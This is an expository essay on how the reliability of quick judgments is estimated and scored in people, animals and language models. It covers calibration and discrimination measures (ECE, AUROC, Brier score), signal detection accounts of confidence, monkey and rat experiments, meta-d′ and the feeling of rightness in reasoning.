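# Judging the reliability of one's own quick judgments: confidence and calibration in people and machines

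## What it means to judge the reliability of a judgment, and how it is scored

Judging the reliability of a judgment means estimating how likely it is to be right. People do this every day, mostly with words such as "probably" or "I'm fairly sure". Psychologists have collected such estimates since the nineteenth century, and meteorologists developed ways to score them. AI researchers now ask for them from language models, which are programs that produce text in response to a prompt.

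*The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1981) begins by asking which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal. Someone might say "Suez" within a second or two and, when pressed, add "about 80% sure". "Suez" is a first-order judgment, a claim about canals that can be checked in an atlas. The "80%" is second-order confidence, an estimate of how likely one's own answer is to be correct, and an atlas can't confirm that estimate.

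"Suez" was also a fast judgment, one the person gave without deliberating. The counterpart for a language model is an answer without a reasoning trace, the extended working that many current models write before they reply. A fast judgment can still come with a confidence level. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff told some of their subjects to examine their gut feelings of certainty and translate them into a number, and warned them that this was very difficult.

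### Before the attempt and after the answer

One can ask for the number at two moments. Pre-attempt confidence is the estimated chance of success before trying ("would I know which canal is longer?"). Post-answer confidence is the estimated chance that a given answer is right ("is it really Suez?"). They sound like the same estimate made twice, but Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a paper on language models, argue that they are different probabilities, because different information is available at each point:

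pre-attempt confidence = P(correct | question)

post-answer confidence = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Suppose a model answers one question eight times, with some randomness, and gets it right five times. Before any attempt, the best possible estimate of its chance of being right is 5/8, or 62.5%, for all eight attempts. After the answers are in, the ideal confidence is close to 100% for the five right answers and close to zero for the three wrong ones. Confidence before and after an attempt can therefore differ without either being mistaken. Pre-attempt confidence can separate easy questions from hard ones, but not right from wrong attempts at the same question. A fast judgment has no reasoning trace to inspect afterward, though the answer itself is still new information. The scores below apply to confidence given before or after an attempt, as long as the two kinds are not compared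 with each other.

### Calibration

Two judges, A and B, each answer ten quick questions that have many possible answers, and each gets seven right. A states 70% confidence every time. B states 95% confidence on the seven right answers and 75% on the three wrong ones. The stated confidence, p, is a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, c, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Confidence is calibrated if, among the answers given at any level of confidence r, a share r is right:

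P(c = 1 | p = r) = r

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared a judge to a thermometer. A reading of 32°F on a good thermometer means the same thing every time, and so should a good judge's "70%". A passes this test, since exactly 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence were right. B fails at both confidence levels, because the answers at 95% were all right and the answers at 75% were all wrong.

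A calibration curve plots this, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show too much confidence, and points above it show too little. A's curve is a single point on the diagonal. B's has one point slightly above it (95% stated, 100% right) and one far below it (75% stated, 0% right).

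The simplest summary is overconfidence:

overconfidence = mean of p − mean of c

For A, mean confidence minus accuracy is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. For B, it is 0.89 − 0.70 = 0.19, so B is overconfident by 0.19. A negative difference would mean underconfidence.

Subtracting the percentage of correct answers from mean confidence can hide miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's instructions included a table of answers from an imaginary subject called Baruch, who got 72 of 100 questions right. He was right 60% of the time when he said 50%, and only 80% of the time when he said he was certain. Yet his mean confidence was exactly 72%, so his overconfidence score was zero.

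Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure in machine learning, avoids this by taking the size of each gap before averaging. One sorts the n answers into bins by confidence, compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and weights each gap by the number of answers nₘ in the bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |share rightₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

Baruch's ECE is 0.12, with one bin for each number he used. A's ECE is 0. B's is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.26. This is higher than B's overconfidence of 0.19 because ECE adds the slight underconfidence on the right answers to the large overconfidence on the wrong ones, instead of subtracting it.

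Calibration is judged over sets of answers. If A says "70%" and the answer turns out wrong, that alone doesn't show that A's confidence was mistaken, because three in ten answers at that level should be wrong. In a medical example from *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026), a 70% chance of disease is well calibrated if about 70% of all the patients given that figure have the disease. The figure can't be checked against any one patient. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 2013), a review of research up to 1980, explains that on the subjectivist view a probability expresses a degree of belief, so there is no correct value in the world to compare it with. Certainty is a partial exception, because a single wrong answer at "100%" rules out perfect calibration, though a single right one is little evidence of it.

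Calibration also depends on which questions are counted. Suppose five of A's questions were easy and A got all of them right, while the other five were hard and A got two right. If A's average confidence was 70% on each half, A is calibrated over all ten questions but underconfident by 30 points on the easy half and overconfident by 30 points on the hard half. A claim that A is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the questions.

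### Discrimination

A's 70% doesn't help anyone find the three wrong answers. B's numbers identify them perfectly, so anyone who rechecks the answers B rated at 75% will catch every error. This second quality is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers the judge uses. Psychologists often call it metacognitive sensitivity, and forecasters use a closely related concept called resolution.

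The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes how to calculate it. Confidence above a chosen cut-off counts as high. Each cut-off gives one point on a graph, with the share of wrong answers that got high confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers that did on the vertical axis. Moving the cut-off through the whole scale and joining the points produces the curve, and AUROC is the area under it.

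The area has a simpler reading, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. A has the same confidence in both answers in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. B has higher confidence in the right answer in every pair, so its AUROC is 1.

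AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, so it doesn't measure whether they are too high or too low. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme example of someone who assigns 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect, but confidence is far too high for the wrong answers, and a user who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled. If confidence doesn't discriminate at all, a user can't use it to tell which answers to doubt.

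Fleming and Lau prefer AUROC to the simple correlations between confidence and accuracy that were long common in memory research, because a person who reports low confidence in everything will have a lower correlation even if their introspection is fine. But AUROC tends to rise when the task gets easier, so comparing judges of different ability requires a measure that accounts for this, such as meta-d′.

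### The Brier score, and why honesty pays

ECE and AUROC each cover one quality. The Brier score responds to both. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − c)²

Each of A's seven right answers adds 0.3² = 0.09 and each of its three wrong ones adds 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. B's right answers add only 0.0025 each and its wrong ones 0.5625, for an average of 0.17. B therefore has the better (lower) score despite far worse calibration. If B had said 100% and 99%, as in Servajean and Servajean's example, its AUROC would still be 1, but its Brier score would be 0.29, well behind A's.

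The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that grading schemes tempted forecasters to play the system, announcing whatever would score well and not what they thought would happen. He wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to. Squared error does the job, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose the judge believes the chance of being right is q and reports p. Then the expected score is

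q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The judge's choice of report does not affect q(1 − q). The other term penalizes the distance between the report p and the belief q, and it is zero only when p = q. Reporting a number higher or lower than q therefore makes the expected score worse.

In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions. He added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double today's. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale. This is the same as A's score because both know only the overall rate. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.44, or 0.22 on the modern scale. The extra 0.01 is the penalty, (0.2 − 0.3)².

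Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. Let S(P, Q) be the expected reward for reporting P when one's real belief is Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. They treat scores as rewards to maximise, whereas a Brier score is a penalty to minimise; according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the more recent literature has gone over to penalties. The direction makes no difference to the idea.

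Some simple scores fail the test. A linear score is the probability that the judge gave to whatever happened, so it is p if the answer is right and 1 − p if it is wrong. A judge who believes 70% and says so can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one who believes 70% and claims certainty can expect 0.70, so the linear score rewards exaggeration. A score that only checks whether the outcome rated more likely happened is proper but not strictly proper, since a judge who believes 70% can expect the same score by saying 51%, 70% or 99%. The logarithmic score, which is log p for a right answer and log(1 − p) for a wrong one, is strictly proper like Brier's, but it is much harsher at the extremes, where one wrong answer at 100% scores minus infinity. Because honest reports get the best expected score under strictly proper scores, these scores can also serve as training rewards for models.

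### How one number hides two

A and B differ in almost every respect except how much they know.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.19 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 |

A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973, and that Fleming and Lau recount, shows where the Brier scores come from. Group the answers by stated confidence, so that group j holds nⱼ answers at confidence pⱼ, of which a share cⱼ is right, and let c̄ be the share right overall. Then

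Brier score = O + C − R

O = c̄(1 − c̄)

C = Σ (nⱼ / n) × (pⱼ − cⱼ)²

R = Σ (nⱼ / n) × (cⱼ − c̄)²

O depends only on how often the judge is right. C measures miscalibration. R is resolution, which grows as the groups differ more in their share of right answers. The sum is 0.21 + 0 − 0 for A and 0.21 + 0.17 − 0.21 for B. B's resolution is as large as it can be and cancels O, so B's whole score comes from miscalibration.

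So a judge's confidence can be accurate in one sense and dubious in the other. I think which fault is more serious depends on the use. Someone who wants to know which answers to recheck should prefer B. Someone who has to set odds on single answers would lose money on B's 75%s and roughly break even on A's 70%s. B's fault is also easier for an outsider to repair. Anyone with enough of B's record could learn to read "95%" as "right" and "75%" as "wrong", but relabelling A's numbers cannot reveal which three answers were wrong, because A gave every answer the same number.

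Because of the term O, comparing Brier scores can be misleading. Someone who is right 95% of the time and always says "95%" has a Brier score of about 0.05, much better than B's, but shows no discrimination. The score is low because the person knows the subject. Gneiting and Raftery therefore hold that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same set of situations.

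### Why ECE is unstable

A's ECE of exactly zero is somewhat suspicious. A judge who always says 70%, and whose true chance of being right is 70% on every question, is perfectly calibrated. Yet over ten questions this judge gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. With six or eight right the ECE is 0.10, with five or nine it is 0.20, and the average over many sets of ten is about 0.11. Luck in either direction raises ECE because the formula ignores the sign of the gap. With 1,000 answers the average drops to about 0.01.

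Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect under realistic conditions in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were distributed like those of a real image classifier, drew samples of 200 answers, and computed ECE with the most popular setting, 15 bins of equal width. Across a million simulations, ECE was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero. They also found that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models.

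ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all of B's answers into a single bin from 50% to 100% lowers B's ECE from 0.26 to 0.19, and doing the same for Baruch lowers his from 0.12 to zero. Opposite errors can cancel within a wide bin, while narrow bins hold fewer answers each, so chance affects them more. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that ECE can be too high or too low on a finite sample. Bins of equal width are a poor choice when a model is nearly always confident. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reports that modern models' answers often crowd into the last few bins, which then get all the weight. Roelofs and colleagues got less biased results with bins that hold equal numbers of answers.

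These details matter because researchers use ECE to choose between methods for correcting a model's confidence. Roelofs and colleagues tested this use of ECE on ten image classifiers, comparing the choices with those based on a separate estimate of the true calibration error. Choosing by standard ECE gave the right correction method for three of the ten. Their own variant puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Choosing by that variant gave the right method for seven.

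More data helps, but slowly. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an upper bound on ECE's total bias that, even with the best number of bins, shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test answers, so halving it takes eight times as many. If a model can report any value on a continuous scale, no method is reliable without further assumptions. When hardly any two answers share the same confidence, one can't measure how often answers given at exactly 70.13% are correct, and has to assume that answers at nearby levels are correct about equally often. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that any method of estimating a squared version of ECE will, in some cases, be off on average by a fixed amount, however large the sample.

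One proposed method estimates calibration error without bins. It sorts the answers by confidence and multiplies each answer's error, c − p, by its neighbour's. If the confidence is calibrated, the products average out to zero. If it is too high or too low over part of the scale, neighbours tend to err in the same direction, which makes the products positive. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error, but it can fall below it when neighbouring values alternate between overconfidence and underconfidence.

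When people answer only in round numbers, part of the binning problem goes away, because each number can be its own bin. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that their squared measure of calibration was very sensitive to how many different numbers a subject used, so they sorted everyone's answers into the same six groups before computing it. The Brier score needs no bins, which is a good reason to report it alongside any ECE.

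## How confidence can be computed from the evidence behind a decision

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of how an observer tells two possibilities apart using unreliable evidence. It gives the simplest account of how someone who answers "Suez, about 80% sure" arrives at the 80%. The person uses the same evidence to choose an answer and to estimate how likely that answer is to be right. Researchers have worked this out mainly for perception, where they can control the strength of the evidence, so the usual example is a cloud of drifting dots rather than a question about canals.

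### A noisy signal and a criterion

A person watches dots that drift up or down, equally often, and has to say which. In the model, the motion produces a single number in the person's nervous system, x, which tends to be positive for upward motion and negative for downward motion. Noise makes x vary even when the motion is identical. Across trials, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +d′/2 for upward motion or −d′/2 for downward motion. The distance between the two means, d′ ("d-prime"), therefore measures how well the person can tell the directions apart.

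The person chooses by comparing x with a criterion. For an unbiased observer the criterion is zero, so the answer is "up" if x is above zero and "down" otherwise. This rule gives the right answer 69% of the time at d′ = 1 and 84% at d′ = 2.

Confidence comes from the distance between x and the criterion. An x just above zero could almost as easily have come from downward motion, while an x far above zero rarely does. To turn the distance into a probability, one compares the heights of the two bell curves at x:

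log (height of "up" curve / height of "down" curve)

= ½(x + d′/2)² − ½(x − d′/2)²

= d′x

Since both directions are equally common, the chance that the chosen one is right is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d′|x|))

If d′ = 1 and x is 0.5, the "up" curve has a height of 0.40 and the "down" curve 0.24, so "up" has a 62% chance of being right. If x is 2, the heights are 0.130 and 0.018, and the chance is 88%. At x = 0 the chance is 50%, which is the lowest it can be for the more likely answer.

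An observer who uses this formula is perfectly calibrated. At a distance of 2, for example, the observer is 88% confident, and 88% of the choices made at that distance are right. But even this ideal observer has limited discrimination, with an AUROC of only about 0.66 at d′ = 1, because noise sometimes pushes x a long way in the wrong direction and the observer can't tell from x when this has happened.

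The formula requires d′ as well as x. Suppose the true d′ is 1 but the observer believes it is 2. The same two signals now produce 73% and 98% instead of 62% and 88%. AUROC doesn't change, but the observer is overconfident. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) simulated this mistake in a more general model. It held the actual noise fixed, varied the observer's belief about it, and found a range of patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (Khalvati, Kiani and Rao, 2021) similarly reproduced the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard tasks and less so on easy ones, with an observer who reasons correctly from incomplete knowledge. Someone with miscalibrated confidence may therefore be reasoning well from the evidence but with a wrong idea of how noisy it is.

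Researchers still dispute whether people compute anything like this formula. *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence* (Locke, Landy and Mamassian, 2022) sorts the proposals into three kinds. People might work out the probability of being right from a full probability distribution, use the strength of the evidence as a stand-in, or rely on visible cues to difficulty. Another possible cue is fluency, the ease with which an answer comes. Some work favours the more sophisticated proposals. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review, proposes that people are sensitive to the reliability of their evidence as well as its strength. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* found that people's bets on a sound's location and pitch closely tracked the uncertainty of models trained on the same tasks.

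### Rats that wait and monkeys that bet

The model predicts that as the motion gets stronger, confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones. At d′ = 1, the average distance of x from the criterion is 1.01 when the answer is right and 0.64 when it is wrong. At d′ = 3, the figures are 1.64 and 0.44. Strong motion rarely produces an x on the wrong side of zero, and when it does, x is usually close to zero. If a subject's confidence depended only on how hard the stimulus was, it would be the same for right and wrong answers to the same stimulus.

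Animals can't report percentages, but they can show confidence by what they are willing to risk. In a 2008 study, neuroscientists trained rats to sort odours into two categories and varied how close each odour was to the boundary between them. While the rats chose, the researchers recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The firing rates of many of these neurons closely matched the predictions of a confidence model like the one above. The researchers found that the firing could not readily be explained by a simpler account, in which the rats had learned how often each odour led to a reward. In another version of the task, the reward came after a delay, and the rats were willing to wait longer for it when the model implied higher confidence. The researchers concluded that fairly simple operations can produce confidence, without the conscious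 awareness others had thought necessary.

In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) had two rhesus monkeys judge the direction of moving dots. The monkeys watched the dots for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, waited, and then looked toward one of two targets to report the direction. They got a drink for a correct answer and a short time-out with no drink for a wrong one. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the wait, at least half a second after the dots had gone. The monkeys could choose it instead of reporting a direction and get a certain but smaller drink, about 80% of the full amount. Because they didn't know in advance whether this sure bet would appear, they had to form a judgment about the direction on every trial.

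The monkeys took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief, but they might simply have learned that such displays are hard. When the sure bet appeared and they turned it down, however, they were right more often than on trials of the same difficulty with no sure bet. This held at almost every motion strength and duration, and even when the researchers replayed exactly the same dots. So the monkeys were declining the particular judgments that were likely to be wrong, which they could only do with information that varied from one viewing of a display to the next. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* found the same advantage in two monkeys. Briefly silencing neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the brain shifted both their choices and their confidence, though only transiently, which is more direct evidence that the two share an input.

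Kiani and Shadlen also recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in planning eye movements. A neuron's firing rose when the monkey was about to choose the target that the neuron responded to, and fell when the monkey was about to choose the opposite target. On trials where the monkey would later take the sure bet, firing was intermediate even before the sure bet appeared.

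Firing rates on sure-bet trials varied significantly less than they would have if the intermediate average came from a mixture of high-firing and low-firing trials, each reflecting a firm decision. To test whether weak motion might simply affect the neurons and the bets separately, the researchers subtracted each neuron's average response to each motion strength and direction. The remaining fluctuations still predicted whether the monkey would take the sure bet.

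Kiani and Shadlen explained these results with a version of the signal-detection model that unfolds over time. Evidence for one direction or the other accumulates until it reaches a bound or the dots disappear. The monkey then takes the sure bet if the chance of being right, given the accumulated evidence and the time it took, falls below some level. Time matters because evidence that builds up slowly probably came from weak motion, so the same amount of evidence justifies less confidence when it took longer to gather. They fitted the model's only three free parameters to how often the monkeys took the sure bet and to their accuracy when it wasn't offered, and then predicted their accuracy on trials where they turned it down. The prediction accounted for 95% of the variance.

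Kiani and Shadlen argued that this removes the need for "metacognitive explanations" of how the monkeys monitored their certainty, since the neurons that formed the decision also carried the confidence. That seems right for this task, but a monkey could use the sure bet only to avoid a doubtful choice, not to report that a choice it had already made was a mistake. Recognizing such a mistake is hard to explain with a single signal.

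### One signal or two

People often know they have made an error, such as pressing the wrong key, almost as soon as they make it and before anyone tells them. Recordings of electrical activity on the scalp show a signal, the error-related negativity, at around the moment of the wrong response.

In a first-order account of confidence, one signal, x, drives both the choice and the confidence in it. Such an account can't explain this kind of error detection. Believing that "up" was probably wrong means putting its chance of being right below 50%. But if x had favoured "down", the observer would have answered "down". Because the choice always follows x, x can never count against the choice, and confidence can't fall below 50%.

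One way around this is what Fleming and Daw call the postdecisional model, in which the observer adds a new sample of evidence to the old one after choosing. The total may then favor the other option. This explains changes of mind, but it relies on new evidence to do so.

Fleming and Daw propose a second-order account, in which the brain holds two signals, one that drives the choice and another that informs confidence. Each has its own noise, and the two are correlated to some degree. To rate confidence in the choice, the observer combines the confidence signal with the choice itself and with beliefs about how noisy and how correlated the two signals are. Fleming and Daw compare this to judging someone else's decision after watching the same dots and seeing their answer, but without access to what they perceived.

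The arithmetic is easy when the noise in the two signals is independent. Let both have d′ = 1, and suppose the person has answered "up". Answers are right 69% of the time, so the answer alone gives odds of 0.69 to 0.31 in favour of "up", or 0.81 on a logarithmic scale. The confidence signal, y, adds its own d′y:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.81 + y)))

If y is 2, the two sources agree and confidence is 94%. If y is 0, the confidence signal is uninformative, but confidence is still 69% because the person can rely on their usual accuracy. If y is −2, confidence drops to 23%, and the person should conclude that the answer was probably wrong. This can happen without new evidence, because the contrary signal may have been present all along without determining the response.

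Error detection works less often when the noise in the decision signal and the noise in the confidence signal are more correlated, because the confidence signal then repeats more of the decision signal's errors. If the two signals are identical, the second-order account reduces to the first-order one, and error detection disappears. Fleming and Daw's simulations show that raising the correlation makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even when task performance and the precision of the confidence signal stay the same.

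A brain with two signals could choose more accurately by combining them first, but it would then have no separate signal left for detecting errors. The second-order account therefore depends on the assumption that something prevents this, such as separate pathways or pressure to respond quickly. That is plausible for hurried key presses but less obviously right for considered choices, and Fleming and Daw don't claim that confidence always comes from second-order computation.

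Unlike a first-order account, theirs treats the choice itself as evidence, so it predicts that confidence ratings will separate right answers from wrong ones better just after a choice than just before it. Siedlecka and colleagues had already tested this. People studied an anagram, saw a possible solution, and rated their confidence either before or after deciding whether it was correct. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better when the decision came first. The model also predicts lower confidence after the decision, and confidence was lower, but not significantly so. The experiment supports the second-order account but is not conclusive, because more time to think might produce some of the same advantage.

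The split between right and wrong answers, by contrast, doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because Fleming and Daw showed that first-order, postdecisional and second-order models all produce it. The recordings don't settle the matter either, though several fit a first-order account. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that shortly before a monkey reported its choice, the activity of LIP neurons carried information about whether the choice was right. *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions* combined scalp recordings with brain imaging and located a confidence signal in people's prefrontal cortex at or near the time of the decision and before the response. A first-order signal can also emerge from training alone. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes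 an artificial neural network that came to represent its choices and its confidence with a single variable, much as LIP neurons do. Researchers have since tested both accounts in language models.

### Metacognitive efficiency

If confidence has its own sources of noise, it would be useful to measure how much information is lost between the decision and the confidence judgment. AUROC alone can't measure this loss because it also depends on d′. Even for an ideal first-order observer, it rises from about 0.66 at d′ = 1 to about 0.80 at d′ = 2. Someone with an AUROC of 0.66 is therefore using all the available evidence if their d′ is 1, but losing much of it if their d′ is 2.

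Maniscalco and Lau's solution, published in 2012, was to express confidence in the same units as performance. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, explains the procedure. One first calculates d′ from the choices alone. From the confidence ratings one then draws the curve whose area is AUROC, and asks what d′ an ideal first-order observer would need in order to produce that curve, given the person's actual bias toward one answer or the other. The result is meta-d′, and dividing it by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency:

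efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

A person with d′ = 2 and an AUROC of 0.66 has a meta-d′ of about 1 and an efficiency of about 0.5. Their confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer doing a much harder task. An efficiency of 1 means that confidence is as informative as expected from the person's performance.

Human studies find values both above and below 1. The clearest failures occur in blindsight, a condition that can follow damage to the visual cortex. Patients may locate objects in the blind part of their visual field well above chance, yet have little idea which trials they got right. In healthy people the losses are smaller and could have several causes.

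- Noise may enter between the decision and the confidence rating. Fleming simulated an observer with d′ = 2 and added noise to the signal behind the ratings but not to the one behind the choices. Accuracy stayed the same, while efficiency fell to about 64%.
- The standards for each rating may drift, so that evidence that earns "fairly sure" at one moment earns "very sure" a minute later. Shekhar and Rahnev built a model of this kind.
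- People may be unsure how noisy their own evidence is, and so misjudge what a given signal is worth. Another recent model, CASANDRE, starts from this idea.

Efficiencies above 1 are hard to explain on the first-order account, in which confidence can never contain more information than the choice did. Maniscalco and Lau suggested that such values might be artifacts of estimation. Fleming and Daw reply that they occur routinely in experiments and are expected if the confidence signal has evidence of its own. Their simulated observers reached efficiencies above 1 when the confidence signal was much less noisy than the decision signal, and these were also the observers that detected their own errors.

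This also makes lower values harder to interpret. A person might lose information through noisy ratings, gain some from a second signal, and end up with an efficiency of exactly 1. The ratio gives only the net result, so a value of 1 doesn't prove that no information was lost.

### What the ratio still depends on

Dividing by d′ was meant to remove the influence of performance. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures, partly to see whether this works. He first lowered confidence on a few right answers and raised it on a few wrong ones. Every measure dropped, which confirmed that they all respond to what they are supposed to measure.

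To test the effect of difficulty, he compared easy and hard trials in three datasets with a total of 970 participants. Measures with no correction for performance, including AUROC and meta-d′ itself, rose strongly as the task got easier. The ratio meta-d′/d′ was much less affected, but it tended to fall on easier trials, by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, so dividing by d′ overcorrects slightly. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, as some researchers do, overcorrects by 0.58 standard deviations. These results apply to changes in the stimulus. If a task becomes harder because people have to remember something else at the same time, their ability to monitor themselves might actually change.

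The ratio also rises when people use the upper part of the confidence scale more, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations in Rahnev's data. This is a flaw, because a measure of whether people are confident at the right times should not depend on how often they say "very sure". A bias toward one of the two answers had no significant effect on any of the measures, but the only suitable dataset had ten participants and a two-point confidence scale, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

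Meta-d′ also assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. This may be wrong when the two answers differ in kind, as in "I saw something" and "I saw nothing". Confidence might then be more informative after "yes" than after "no". In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco warns that this pattern could arise either because the person monitors one kind of answer better than the other or because the curves have different widths. Confidence ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. He recommends assuming equal widths unless one can estimate them by other means, for instance by changing the rewards for each answer. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* applies alternative measures based on information theory to a face-matching task.

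These problems are not serious when comparing the same people under two similar conditions, but using the ratio to rank individuals is much harder. Rahnev found that estimates from odd and even trials agreed well once each used at least 100 trials. But when he compared the same 70 people on different days, the reliability of the ratio was only 0.29 with 200 trials and 0.42 with 400, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Average confidence was far more stable, with a reliability above 0.86 however many trials he used, so a single session measures how confident a person tends to be much better than how efficiently their confidence tracks their accuracy.

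## The feeling of being right about a first answer

People make confident mistakes on some questions even when they have all the information they need. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

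The problem belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles for which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In *Meta-Reasoning*, a review of research on how people monitor their own thinking, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) point out that most people can find the right answer, and that they fail because they don't take the time to reconsider.

Psychologists often describe such cases with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, effortless reasoning from slow, effortful deliberation. In the traditional version, a fast answer comes first and deliberation may or may not correct it. This doesn't explain what makes people deliberate. In 2009 Valerie Thompson proposed that a first answer comes with a feeling of rightness, a sense that it is correct. People keep the answer if the feeling is strong and think again if it is weak. The feeling is a kind of second-order confidence,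 and on Thompson's theory it affects what people do even when nobody asks them to rate their confidence.

### Answering the same question twice

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) tested the idea with a method now called the two-response procedure. A person reads a problem, gives the first answer that comes to mind, and rates how right it feels. The person then sees the problem again and gives a final answer, with no time limit. Researchers can compare the rating with the time spent rethinking and with whether the answer changed.

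The three researchers did this with four reasoning tasks, given to 60, 48, 128 and 64 people. In each task, lower ratings went with longer rethinking and more changed answers. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, found the same in two experiments, each with 40 students who judged whether the conclusions of 48 short logical arguments followed from the premises. The correlation between a student's ratings and rethinking times averaged −0.44 in one experiment and −0.42 in the other. In the first experiment, the answers that students later changed had an average rating of 3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the answers they kept. The students spent 20 seconds rethinking the answers they changed and 11 seconds on the rest.

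These correlations don't prove that a weak feeling of being right makes people reconsider, because a confusing problem might independently lower the rating and lengthen the rethinking. Reconsidering also raised accuracy only slightly, from 60% to 62% in the first experiment and from 61% to 63% in the second, on a task where guessing would score 50%. Students changed about 17% of their answers. Since the only options were "yes" and "no", every change either corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong, and these figures imply that about four in ten changes did the latter.

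### Ease as a cue

A weak feeling of rightness is not a reliable sign that an answer is wrong. Stewart and colleagues found that people rated this feeling higher after right answers than after wrong ones, but whether the answer was right accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings.

The leading explanation is that the feeling comes largely from fluency, which is how easily the answer comes to mind. In the 2011 experiments, the faster people gave a first answer, the more right it felt. Ackerman and Thompson report that people feel confident in quick answers whether or not the answers are correct.

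Suppose four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and the rule is "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Testing the rule requires turning over the A and the 7, because only an A paired with something other than a 3 would break it. Many people choose the A and the 3, the two cards the rule mentions. In 2013, psychologists gave 104 people a version of this puzzle, one card at a time, with the two-response procedure. Decisions to choose a card named in the rule were faster and felt more right than other decisions. People also spent less time rethinking them and changed them less often. Choosing the named card is correct for the A but wrong for the 3, so how easily an answer comes is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

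How quickly a solution appears can affect whether people judge it to be correct. Ackerman and Thompson describe an experiment that controlled the timing, so that the effect could not be explained by something else that influences both speed and confidence, such as the difficulty of the problem. People saw an anagram, an equation or a word puzzle, followed by a possible solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted solutions that appeared after 50 milliseconds more often than solutions that appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether the solutions were right or wrong.

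Stewart and colleagues tested whether a delay after the answer comes to mind has the same effect, since people might judge an answer by how long the whole response took, including the hand movement. On half the trials, they slowed the computer mouse during the first response, which added about three seconds. Average ratings were nearly the same with the normal and slow mouse (5.12 and 5.10 in the first experiment, 4.57 and 4.48 in the second). Rethinking times and the number of changed answers didn't differ significantly either.

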